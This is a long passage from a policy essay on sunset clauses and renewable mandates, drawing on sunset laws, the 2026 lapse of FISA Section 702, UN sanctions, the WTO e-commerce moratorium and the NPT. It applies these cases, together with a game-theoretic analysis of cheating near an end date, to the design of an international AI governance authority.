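Early supporters of sunset laws also warned against judging them by how many agencies they closed. A report in the Alaska Legislature's committee files calls this number the wrong measure. The report draws on a questionnaire by Common Cause, the campaign group whose Colorado branch had popularised sunset laws. More than half of the states with such laws told Common Cause that an important benefit was greater experience of, and interest in, overseeing agencies.

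If the reviews had saved a lot of money, state budgets should show it. Baugus and Bose cite a study by Jonathan Waller, who found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. To reconcile this with the savings that Texas reports, they suggest that wasteful states may have been more likely to adopt sunset laws, which then brought their spending down to the level of other states. That would also explain why some states dropped the process once the early reviews had dealt with the worst problems, much as in the example of the five renewals.

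Florida had a clear success in 1980, when it ended state regulation of trucking through its sunset law. Another report in the Alaska Legislature's files describes the review as one of the most intensive that Florida's two chambers had ever conducted. The Florida Trucking Association lobbied vigorously to keep the regulation and lost. Without the sunset law, it would only have needed to block a repeal, which would presumably have been easier.

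### The surveillance law that lapsed in 2026

The US Congress has never adopted a general sunset law for federal agencies, although the Senate passed one by 87 votes to 1 in 1978. But Congress does set expiry dates for some surveillance powers. The best-known is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies. A special court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time, instead of issuing a separate order for each target. The agencies also collect messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

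Section 702 grew out of the Protect America Act, a temporary law that Congress passed in August 2007. The act was to last 180 days, and it expired in February 2008. Congress enacted Section 702 that July, also with an end date. It has set a new end date at every renewal since and has generally used the renewals to amend the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

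The 2024 renewal responded to improper searches by the FBI, which observers had blamed on weak supervision. Congress required annual training, extra checks on politically sensitive searches, and penalties for staff who broke the rules. It also banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. But the law also widened the range of companies that must help with collection and added drug trafficking to the subjects that agencies may collect on. Whether the renewal improved the law depends on what one thinks was wrong with it.

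*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports from official statistics that FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 renewal cannot account for the whole drop, because the FBI already used internally the approval procedures that Congress wrote into law. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to tighten its practice, but the figures are not enough to establish whether it did.

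The next deadline was 20 April 2026. The House of Representatives rejected an 18-month extension without changes and a five-year extension with some changes, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026). Congress then moved the deadline to 30 April, and later to 12 June. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal until 2029, in a bill that also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. On 5 June the Senate refused, 47 to 52, to take up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026).

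President Trump then announced that Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, would temporarily run the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Democrats said that he had no relevant experience and withdrew their support. In *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*, Shutt (2026) reports that this stopped the negotiations, and Congress missed a Section 702 deadline for the first time in nearly two decades. EPIC, a privacy group, instead blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms it wanted (*FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026).

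On either account, the law lapsed for reasons other than a majority's considered judgment that the country would be better off without it. An AI authority could lapse in the same way, over an appointment or a trade dispute. Founders estimating how often a good authority would fail to be renewed should therefore account for disputes that have little to do with AI.

Yet collection under Section 702 did not stop. When Congress created the power, it allowed existing orders and directives to last until their own expiry dates (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

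Senator Chuck Grassley warned before the lapse that this protection was uncertain and would lead to litigation. Companies might refuse to cooperate with a programme whose law had expired. The government can cite the court's 2008 ruling that directives under the expired Protect America Act still bound the companies that had received them. In November 2026 Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, though he still wanted a quick renewal in case companies stopped complying.

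By 18 November Congress had still not decided whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, describes senior Democrats pressing for renewal before the new Congress took office. Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform. The end date gave critics of the law a strong position, but five months after the law lapsed they had not yet won a change to it.

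Critics of another surveillance power had more success. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI obtain business records. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The next renewal deadline helped to correct this. Congress let Section 215 lapse briefly, then restored it in the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. At a later deadline the two chambers failed to agree on a text, so Section 215 lapsed again without Congress having decided to end it, though investigators could still use it in cases that had begun earlier.

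### Laws that outlived their end dates, and one that did not

Governments can sometimes avoid the effect of a law's expiry by using another power. The US Export Administration Act let the government restrict exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. When it lapsed, presidents declared a national emergency and kept much the same controls in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Congress was therefore under little pressure to pass a new law quickly, though it eventually passed a permanent replacement.

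Grassley and Senator Tom Cotton prepared for something similar in 2026. Six days before Section 702 lapsed, they urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", authorising surveillance to fill the gap. They also asked officials to work out which targets the government might lose and how else it could collect the same intelligence.

A substitute of this kind reduces the risk that a good law lapses by accident, but raises the risk that a bad law stays in force after legislators deliberately let it expire. For export controls, it also moved the decision from Congress to the president, when an end date should return the decision to Congress.

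The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which had an expiry date, soon after the Birmingham pub bombings. It then renewed or replaced the Act for decades until it passed permanent legislation. Ministers presented the renewals as orders that members could accept or reject but not amend. A member who disliked one power in the Act therefore had to choose between keeping all of its powers and letting them all lapse, and most members voted to keep them.

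Congress did let the American Independent Counsel statute expire. It had passed the law after the Watergate scandal so that judges, rather than the president's own officials, would choose prosecutors to investigate senior members of the government. Independent counsels went on to investigate administrations of both parties, and after Kenneth Starr's long investigation of President Clinton, many Democrats as well as Republicans opposed the law. Starr himself argued against renewing it. After it expired, the Justice Department wrote weaker rules of its own for appointing special counsels.

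This case fits Jefferson's argument, because opponents of the law only had to let it lapse. It is less clear that Congress corrected an error. The law's defenders could argue that it expired because it worked, since both parties disliked a prosecutor they could not control. Members of an AI authority might come to dislike effective inspectors for the same reason.

### When legislators look again

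Legal scholars disagree about what temporary laws do for a legislature. Jacob Gersen argues that they let legislators decide in stages, learn from early results, and keep power that might otherwise pass to the executive. Sofia Ranchordás makes a related case for temporary and experimental laws where technology changes quickly. Rebecca Kysar, who has studied the US tax code, is more sceptical, because politicians can seek support from the same lobbyists each time a tax break expires, as the credit for wind power repeatedly did. John Finn examines whether end dates in counter-terrorism laws lead to real public deliberation.

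Gersen's argument about learning fits the 2024 renewal of Section 702, when Congress had evidence of improper searches and changed the rules for searches. His argument about power is right only where the executive has no substitute for the expired law. In November 2026 three senior officials had to write to Congress asking it to restore Section 702, whereas presidents who wanted export controls could declare an emergency. Kysar's worry fits the complaints about lobbying in Texas and the decision of some states to give up sunset review, though the trucking industry's defeat in Florida suggests that a thorough review can overcome lobbying.

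Finn's concern is harder to dismiss. British MPs repeatedly debated their terrorism law but could not amend it when they renewed it. In 2026 more than 25 civil society groups objected to adding Section 702 to the US defence bill late in the process, because members of Congress would then have no separate vote on a warrant requirement. A legislature can therefore debate a law and renew it on time without having had a chance to fix it.

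In the cases that look most like real reviews, someone with enough time and staff examined the law before the vote, as in Texas and Florida, or outsiders exposed what the government was doing with it, as Snowden did. Legislators could also amend the law, not just accept or reject it. McMurtry reports similar findings from a 1992 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures. The states most satisfied with their sunset laws had shifted their attention from small licensing boards to major agencies, committed enough staff, and put less emphasis on closing agencies.

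None of this required an automatic end date, and several states kept the reviews after dropping automatic expiry. McMurtry still thinks the threat of termination gives a review special weight, even if legislators rarely carry it out. This is plausible, since agencies and their allies can ignore a report more safely than a deadline. But a threat strong enough to make legislators deal with bad laws will sometimes cause good ones to lapse.

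Texas limits the damage from such mistakes by letting an abolished agency keep its full powers for a year, and Congress did so for Section 702 by letting existing court orders continue. The extra time lets legislators reverse a lapse before it does much harm, but in 2026 it also let Congress postpone the decision.

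## What happens when an international body comes up for renewal

Legislatures usually decide by majority whether to renew a law. International bodies often need much wider agreement, and some give particular members a veto. A veto can only block a decision, so its effect depends on what happens when no decision is made. A member with a veto can keep a measure with no end date in force by blocking every attempt to lift it, but can end a measure with a fixed term by blocking its renewal.

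### The reverse veto

In 1993, the legal scholar David Caron used the term *reverse veto* for a member's power to keep an indefinite measure in force by blocking its termination. He was writing about the UN Security Council, where a substantive decision needs nine of fifteen votes and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Ending an open-ended measure takes a new decision, so one permanent member can keep the measure in force even if the other fourteen members want to end it.

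The sanctions on Iraq are the best-known case. The UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set no end date. After the war, *Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and committed the Council to reviewing the sanctions every sixty days. But the ban stayed in force unless the Council decided to ease it, and the United States or Britain could veto that decision.

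The conditions for lifting the ban were also vague. MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, noted that they included compliance with "all other relevant resolutions". Some members took this to cover a resolution on Iraq's treatment of its own people, which set no precise test for compliance. A permanent member that wanted to keep the sanctions could nearly always name a condition Iraq had not met.

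The general trade ban did great harm to ordinary Iraqis and ended only in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown the Iraqi government. According to Uppsala University's *Iraq*, the restrictions on weapons of mass destruction, missiles and civil nuclear work lasted until December 2010, more than seven years after the fall of the government that had prompted them.

An end date would have given the same power to other states. By the late 1990s, Russia, France and China all wanted to ease the sanctions. If the sanctions had expired each year unless renewed, any one of the three could have ended them by vetoing renewal, even while Iraq was obstructing weapons inspectors.

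After this experience the Council began to set time limits. In May 2000 it imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, then at war, and let it expire a year later, after the two countries had signed a peace agreement. New sanctions on the Taliban and Liberia also had end dates. *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette, 2002) described this change as the end of unlimited sanctions, but in 2006 the Council imposed sanctions on North Korea without an end date.

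Between 2001 and 2003, Security Council members tried and failed to agree on a general rule for how long sanctions should last. In *Terminating Security Council Sanctions*, Boon (2014) writes that members of a working group thought sanctions should last until they had achieved their aims, but many of them also wanted every sanction to have a time limit. These principles conflict whenever the time limit arrives before the aims are met. Boon observes that UN sanctions tend to last much longer than those of African regional organisations. She asks whether twelve months should become the default, so that the Council would have to justify any sanctions without an end date.

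### Both defaults in an AI authority

If an AI authority can make major decisions only when the United States and China both agree, as MIRI's draft treaty initially requires, either government can keep indefinite limits in force by blocking their repeal. Under a fixed term, either can end the limits by refusing to renew them.

The reverse veto would be weaker in an AI treaty with a withdrawal clause than it was over Iraq, because a party could leave the treaty, whereas no UN member can opt out of Security Council sanctions. If China wanted to lift the treaty's limits and the United States refused, China could give notice of withdrawal, but it would have to do so openly and might have to wait a year and give its reasons. Under a fixed term, it would only have to disagree about the conditions for renewal until the term expired.

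Suppose the United States holds 52% of the votes and major decisions need two-thirds, as in Forethought's proposal for a joint AGI project. The other members hold 48% between them, so they can neither abolish the body nor renew it without American support. To do either, the United States needs only another 14.7% of the total, or about three in ten of the other members' votes.

| Voting rule | Indefinite mandate | Fixed term |
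|---|---|---|
| The United States and China must both agree | Either can keep the body in existence, and abolishing it takes both | Either can end the body, and renewing it takes both |
| The United States has 52% and decisions need two-thirds | The United States can keep the body alone, but needs 14.7% more to abolish it | The United States can end the body alone, but needs 14.7% more to renew it |

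The weighted rule leaves the United States in a strong position under both defaults, but its allies should still care which one the founders choose. If the mandate were indefinite, an American government that wanted to close the project would have to persuade some of those allies, whereas it could let a fixed term expire. It could also threaten to do that to get a better deal, and its allies would have to judge whether the threat was serious.

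Other members could use the rule against the United States by voting together. A group with more than a third of all votes, or about seven in ten of the votes the United States does not hold, could block abolition if the mandate were indefinite and renewal if the term were fixed.

### How North Korea's monitors lost their mandate

The Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. The Council set up the panel in 2009. The UN secretary-general appointed its eight members, who analysed information for the Council's sanctions committee, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*.

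In March 2024 the United States proposed to extend the panel's mandate to 30 April 2025. According to the Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), the Council postponed the vote by six days to allow more negotiation, which seems to have produced no new text. On 28 March thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal. Lederer (2024), reporting for the Associated Press, noted that Russia had repeatedly agreed to the monitoring in the past and that the sanctions themselves remained in place.

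Western governments accused Russia of protecting its own purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. In a *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (2024), published by Japan's mission to the UN, five governments called the veto an attempt to silence independent investigations of North Korea and Russia. Russia's ambassador argued that the panel had become biased and the sanctions outdated. He said renewing the panel would make sense if the Council also agreed to renew the sanctions annually.

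Russia could not end the sanctions, because the United States, Britain or France would have vetoed any proposal to lift them. But it could end the panel, so it offered to keep the panel if the other members set an end date for the sanctions. They refused, and the panel ended. If they had accepted, Russia could have vetoed the renewal of the sanctions a year later.

Green, Gowan and Ungar (2024) wrote in *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea* that the veto would complicate efforts to contain North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, announced their own monitoring team outside the UN. Its first report, on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, came out in May 2025, more than a year after the panel's last.

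The new team can investigate Russia without a Russian expert's agreement, which is an advantage over the old panel, which had Russian and Chinese members and tried to work by consensus. But for the same reason, the new team's findings carry less weight with states outside the group. The Security Council had also urged every government to give the old panel information, and the eleven countries cannot make that request on the Council's behalf.

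The founders of an AI authority could easily repeat this arrangement by accident. They might make the limits on training permanent because a lapse would be dangerous, but give the inspectors a short mandate because inspection is intrusive and expensive. A state that wanted to break the limits could then veto the inspectors' renewal without having to repeal the limits themselves. The states that still obeyed the limits would find it harder to detect violations.

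### Renewal as leverage at the World Trade Organization

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software and films bought online. The promise, usually called the e-commerce moratorium, was temporary, and members regularly renewed it when their trade ministers met. The WTO decides by consensus, so any member could block a renewal.

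This gave members who gained little from the moratorium something to trade. India and South Africa had long argued that it cost developing countries tariff revenue and limited their choices as more goods became digital. Many developing countries valued a separate moratorium on certain intellectual property complaints. Members tended to renew the two together, so a government that wanted one had a reason to support the other.

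A threat to block renewal works best when the member making it would be content to let the agreement lapse. Suppose one country gains 20 a year from a moratorium and another loses 2. The second country can credibly refuse to renew unless it receives something worth at least 2 a year, and the first should be willing to give up to 20. If both countries gained 2, neither could make a credible threat, though one might still bluff. Each renewal reopens this bargain, so a country that loses from the moratorium would prefer frequent renewals.

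WTO ministers met for four days in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 but could not agree on how long to extend the moratorium on e-commerce tariffs, according to Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). The moratorium expired on 30 March, for the first time since 1998.

The American trade office (USTR) said in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that 164 members had agreed to an extension until the end of 2030, but that Brazil and Turkey had blocked it. Third World Network, which is critical of rich countries' trade policy, reported that participants from Africa, South America and Asia instead put much of the blame on the United States for making a permanent ban the centrepiece of its agenda.

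Both accounts could be right. The United States wanted to stop bargaining for the same promise every few years. An extension to the end of 2030 would have been far from permanent, but it would have lasted more than twice as long as the usual two years between ministerial meetings, and members who used renewals as leverage would have lost a chance to do so. A proposal to end repeated bargaining can be the hardest to agree on, because everyone knows it may be their last chance to bargain for a long time.

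*A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (July 2026), from the think tank IISD, concludes that no multilateral commitment now prevents these duties. Expiry allows members to charge them but does not require it. According to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*, a coalition of countries decided in Yaoundé to proceed with a separate agreement on electronic commerce that prohibits the duties among its members. PwC's *WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) reports that 66 members are involved in a parallel effort.

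A partial replacement can preserve much of the value of a tariff ban, because trade between any two participants stays duty-free whatever other countries do. It may preserve much less of the value of a ban on dangerous AI systems if one developer outside the coalition could cause a catastrophe. Trade negotiators can also restore the moratorium after it expires, which may have made them more willing to risk a lapse.

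### The treaty that came up for renewal once

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970. Most of its members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five states that it recognises as nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, and all members were to share in peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty's term was 25 years, as the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted a finite term as a compromise.

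After 25 years, a conference would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority of the parties could make this decision, so no single state could veto it. The conference had no explicit option to end the treaty at once, although a fixed extension could have led to its expiry later.

When the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in 1995 to decide how long to extend it, the nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension. Some non-nuclear states preferred fixed periods, because the nuclear powers would then have to show progress on disarmament before each renewal. More than 100 states had sponsored a proposal for indefinite extension, enough to win a vote. But extending the treaty over the objections of a large minority might have weakened its authority, so the proposal's supporters still had a reason to bargain.

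The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, as part of a package. The parties agreed to strengthen the reviews held every five years. They also adopted objectives, including completing a treaty by 1996 to ban nuclear tests, negotiating a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and continuing efforts to reduce arsenals. A separate resolution, important to the Arab states, called for a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

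Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. States have still not agreed on a treaty banning the production of nuclear material for weapons, or created a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. The non-nuclear states gave up the Non-Proliferation Treaty's end date before the nuclear powers had to deliver most of what they had promised in return.

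The 2000 and 2010 reviews gave non-nuclear states further promises but little means of enforcing them. The reviews of 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026 ended without an agreed outcome. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear powers worked together at the latest conference to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. Ireland and five other non-nuclear states complained afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the nuclear powers.

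These events fit the view that non-nuclear states lost influence when they gave up the end date, but the reviews of 1980 and 1990 had also ended without an agreed final declaration. Two of the four reviews before 1995 succeeded, compared with two of the six since, which is a small difference in a small sample.

The immediate reasons for failure also vary. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant that it occupied. In 2026 the main dispute was between the United States and Iran. The United States insisted that the document rule out Iran ever seeking, developing or acquiring nuclear weapons, while Iran wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. An end date might have given these governments a stronger reason to compromise,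 but it might also have let them block renewal of the whole treaty until their demands were met.

Non-nuclear states won one argument in 2026 by keeping support for the test-ban treaty in the draft despite American attempts to remove it, Flatoff and Kimball report. The draft then failed for other reasons. The conference's president tried to save at least a procedural agreement on strengthening the reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

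The end date probably never gave the non-nuclear states as much leverage as it seemed to. Most of them benefit from the treaty because it helps to keep their neighbours from acquiring nuclear weapons. Letting it expire would have punished the nuclear powers but also endangered the non-nuclear states themselves. Their threat was credible enough to win promises in 1995, when they could offer a consensus in return, but it probably could not have forced the nuclear powers to disarm.

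The alternative also carried a risk that nobody could have foreseen in 1995. If the parties had extended the treaty once, for 25 years, it would have come up for decision in 2020. The pandemic delayed that year's conference until August 2022, six months after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The parties might still have found a majority to continue the treaty, but they would have had to do so in some of the worst conditions since the Cold War.

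As it was, the treaty remained in force through all these failures, with 191 parties by the United Nations' count. The parties have scheduled the next review for 2031. Kimball (2026) argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that support for the treaty remains strong in rhetoric but that governments have done too little to follow through. In 2017, some non-nuclear states negotiated a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

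States without advanced AI companies could face a similar choice. They might accept limits on their own AI development in return for safety and a share of the benefits, with an end date as their guarantee. The leading AI states would later want to remove the end date. If the other states agreed in exchange for promises, as in 1995, they would have little way to enforce them. They would do better to withhold agreement until the leading states had done what they promised, but if letting the agreement lapse would be dangerous, their threat to refuse would be hard to believe.

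### Three temporary bodies that became permanent

Many temporary bodies win renewal so often that their members eventually remove the end date.

The General Assembly created the office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR) for three years from January 1951, mainly to help people displaced by the Second World War and its aftermath. It then renewed the office for five years at a time. In December 2003 it removed the time limit, allowing the office to continue until the refugee problem is solved.

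The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. The G7, a group of rich democracies, set it up in 1989. Its members gave it a series of fixed terms, the last two lasting eight years each, until their ministers made its mandate open-ended in 2019.

The Internet Governance Forum is an annual UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss internet policy but make no binding decisions. It first met in 2006 with a five-year mandate. The General Assembly renewed the mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, and made the forum permanent in December 2025.

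| Body | First term | Last fixed term | End date removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNHCR | 3 years, from 1951 | 5 years | 2003 |
| Financial Action Task Force | 1 year, from 1989 | 8 years | 2019 |
| Internet Governance Forum | 5 years, from 2006 | 10 years | 2025 |

The terms grew longer in all three cases before they disappeared. Members may have learned that the body worked and so needed to check it less often. Or renewal may have become a formality.

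The important changes to UNHCR's work do not seem to have depended on its renewal dates. The Assembly extended the office's help to new groups of refugees through separate resolutions as crises arose in Africa and Asia. Donors could put pressure on it every year, and still can, because it depends almost entirely on voluntary contributions. In 2025, more than twenty years after the end date was removed from its mandate, UNHCR cut about 3,500 staff posts after its funding fell.

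FATF also made its largest change well before its mandate was due to end. It expanded its work to cover terrorist financing in October 2001, within weeks of the September 11 attacks. Its members set its priorities at meetings several times a year, so they did not have to wait for the mandate to expire.

The Internet Governance Forum came closest to a real test. Its founders had asked for a review of whether it should continue. Alongside the 2010 renewal, a UN working group spent about two years on recommendations for improving the forum, including clearer results from its meetings and better participation by developing countries. Critics have made similar complaints ever since. But the forum costs little and has no binding power, so governments that found it disappointing had little reason to close it.

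A long record of renewals is weak evidence that a body is useful if useless bodies are renewed almost as often. Suppose useful bodies are renewed 99% of the time and useless ones 95% of the time, with each decision independent of the last. Someone who began with even odds that a body was useful would put the chance at only about 60% after ten renewals in a row. If useless bodies were renewed only half the time, the same record would make that person more than 99% sure.

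UNHCR won about ten renewals before 2003, but the renewals alone don't show which of these situations it was in. Better evidence is that there were still refugees and no other body was ready to do the work. Governments sometimes let a temporary body end, as they did in 1952 with UNHCR's predecessor, the International Refugee Organization, after deciding that a smaller and cheaper office could handle what remained.

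An accidental lapse looks less likely from these histories than from the North Korean case. But none of the three bodies needed the consent of a permanent member of the Security Council with a strong interest in closing it. A large majority in the General Assembly could renew UNHCR or the forum over the objections of a few states. The Security Council also renewed the North Korea panel routinely for more than a decade, until a state with a veto had something to hide from it. The founders of an AI authority should therefore not assume that a long record of easy renewals guarantees the next one.

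If members renewed an AI project's founding rules every five years without studying them, its first design could still become entrenched, as Forethought fears.

### A promised review that never took place

Members can ignore a review that leaves a mandate in force. The UN's own founding treaty contains an early example.

When governments drafted the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945, many smaller states disliked the veto it gave the Security Council's five permanent members. The great powers would not give up the veto, but they accepted a way to reconsider the Charter later, set out in Article 109. Under its third paragraph, if no review conference had met before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven of the Security Council's eleven members at the time could approve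 it.

This was a fairly strong clause by the standards of scheduled reviews, because the proposal went on the agenda automatically and no permanent member could veto the conference. In 1955 the Assembly decided that a conference should take place "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee of all UN members to work out when that would be. The committee met on and off for more than a decade but never recommended a date, and the conference has still not taken place.

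The Cold War largely explains why the UN never held a conference to review its Charter. In the 1950s, a conference might have deepened the divisions between members without changing anything. Any amendments would also have needed ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any one of those five could have blocked the removal of the veto. Smaller states could have forced a conference to open, but they had little reason to use their influence on one that would probably fail.

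The 1995 NPT conference had a similar task, but its members could not postpone the task indefinitely without putting the treaty's future in doubt. The deadline is probably one reason they met and reached a decision. The Charter did not need a review to remain in force, and it continued unchanged.

More than 85% of UN mandates contain no provision for review or termination, according to Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025). The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) counts more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements since 1946 that gave UN bodies work, an average of about 500 a year. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly that effective reviews were the exception and that members discussed the same mandates year after year, often with only marginal changes to the text.

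A mandate without an end date may still be useful, so these figures do not show that 85% of the UN's work is out of date. A single resolution can also contain several instructions, some of which the UN carried out long ago. But governments have struggled to clear the backlog. The earliest attempt the UN mentions dates from 1954. In 2005 world leaders called for a review of every mandate more than five years old, and officials began to examine them one at a time. The UN now calls that process unmanageable and says the problems the review identified have grown worse.

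The 2025 report proposes including expiry clauses in new resolutions, according to IISD's *UN80 Initiative Launches Report Reviewing Implementation of Mandates*. This would change the default for future mandates without requiring members to agree about the old ones. But if the UN adopted 500 texts a year and gave each a five-year term, after five years its members would face up to 500 renewals a year on top of new business, and they would probably pass most of them without much thought.

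On 31 March 2026 the General Assembly voted 168 to 4 to adopt a resolution on how to create, carry out and review mandates (Global Issues, *UN80*, 2026). During the negotiations, a group of non-governmental organisations had asked governments to protect human rights mandates from "arbitrary or standardised sunset provisions", in a joint submission published by the human rights organisation ISHR (2026).

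Hostile votes are a real risk when a body comes up for renewal. In 2017, the UN Human Rights Council set up a group of experts to investigate abuses in the war in Yemen, with a mandate that had to be renewed each year. In October 2021, after Saudi Arabia, a party to the war, lobbied against renewal, the Council rejected it by 21 votes to 18. No country has a veto on the Council, so even majority voting did not protect the investigators from a government they were investigating. A standard end date would expose such bodies to the same risk as often as it prompted members to close an obsolete committee.

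## How a known end date can undermine cooperation before it arrives

States can react to a mandate's expiry before it happens. If members of an AI authority know in 2035 that its term ends in 2040, their guesses about what will happen then can affect whether they keep their promises, what they build and how much they fear each other.

### Cheating in the last year

Game theorists use the *prisoner's dilemma* to study promises that each side would gain from breaking. Suppose two states agree not to train AI models above a certain size. Each year, each state either keeps the promise (cooperates) or secretly breaks it (cheats), with these payoffs:

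| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A cheats | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A and B each get more that year by cheating, whatever the other does. If they meet only once, both cheat and get 1, although both would have preferred 3.

Repetition can change this because a state that cheats loses future cooperation, as in Fearon's argument about long agreements. It gains 2 now, then gets 1 a year instead of 3. But this deters cheating only if there are later years of cooperation to lose. If the agreement will certainly end after year ten, neither state has a reason to cooperate in year ten, so both cheat. Both can foresee this in year nine, so they have no future cooperation to protect and cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to year eight and every earlier year, back to year one. Game theorists call this *backward induction*, and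 it implies that the two states never cooperate.

Backward induction can't fully explain how states behave, since exporters kept to coffee quotas for years under agreements with end dates. It requires each state to be sure that the other is rational, cares only about the payoffs in the table and will reason in the same way. David Kreps and three other economists showed in 1982 that a little doubt about the other player can sustain cooperation for part of the game. Doubt about the end date can help too. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) shows that cooperation can survive if each player knows privately the latest date at which the game must end. That result is little help with a sunset clause, because the treaty makes the date public. But the members of an AI authority could renew it, so they would not be certain that it would end.

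### How likely renewal has to be

The chance of renewal determines how much a state risks by cheating just before the vote. Let T be the payoff for cheating alone, R the payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both cheat. (In the earlier formula, T was the length of a term.) A term lasts n years, and members renew it with probability r. The discount factor d is how much a state values next year's payoff compared with this year's, so at d = 0.9, a payoff of 1 next year is worth 0.9 now. Assume that cooperation ends for good if either state cheats or the mandate lapses.

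The temptation is strongest in the last year of a term. A state that cheats then gains T − R immediately. It gives up R − P in each later year of cooperation, but those years come only if members renew. A full term of these amounts, valued at its start, is worth (R − P)(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d). Each further term depends on another vote, and counting them all means dividing by 1 − rdⁿ. Cooperation therefore holds in the last year when

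T − R ≤ rd(R − P)A, where A = [(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)]/(1 − rdⁿ)

With R = 3, P = 1, d = 0.9 and five-year terms, cooperation can last only if the chance of renewal is at least about 23% when the temptation T is 5, or about 83% when T is 15. If the chance is lower than required, both states expect cheating in the last year, and by backward induction this undermines cooperation in the earlier years too. The next table shows how the required chance changes with the length of the term.

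| Payoff for cheating alone (T) | One-year terms | Five-year terms | Ten-year terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 23% | 16% |
| 15 | 95% | 83% | 75% |
| More than 21 | Cooperation fails | Cooperation fails | Cooperation fails |

Longer terms help because more years of cooperation depend on each renewal vote. But they help much less when the temptation to defect is large, and above T = 21 even certain renewal, which amounts to a permanent agreement, isn't enough to sustain cooperation.

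The formula may understate this problem for AI because it assumes that a cheater's payoff falls to P once the other state responds. A state that secretly built a system powerful enough to disarm its rivals might never have to accept P, and in that case no mandate would be long enough to deter it. But if MIRI is right about superintelligence, the true payoff for cheating is far below R, and cooperation would depend on whether governments believed this.

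Better inspection can lower the required chance of renewal more than a longer term can. In the example with T = 15, suppose inspectors expose cheating after three months and the other state immediately stops cooperating. The cheater gains at a rate of 15 a year for three months and 1 a year for the other nine, or 4.5 in total. Its advantage over cooperating falls from 12 to 1.5, and the required chance of renewal falls from 83% to about 18%. Doubling the term from five to ten years reduced it only to 75%.

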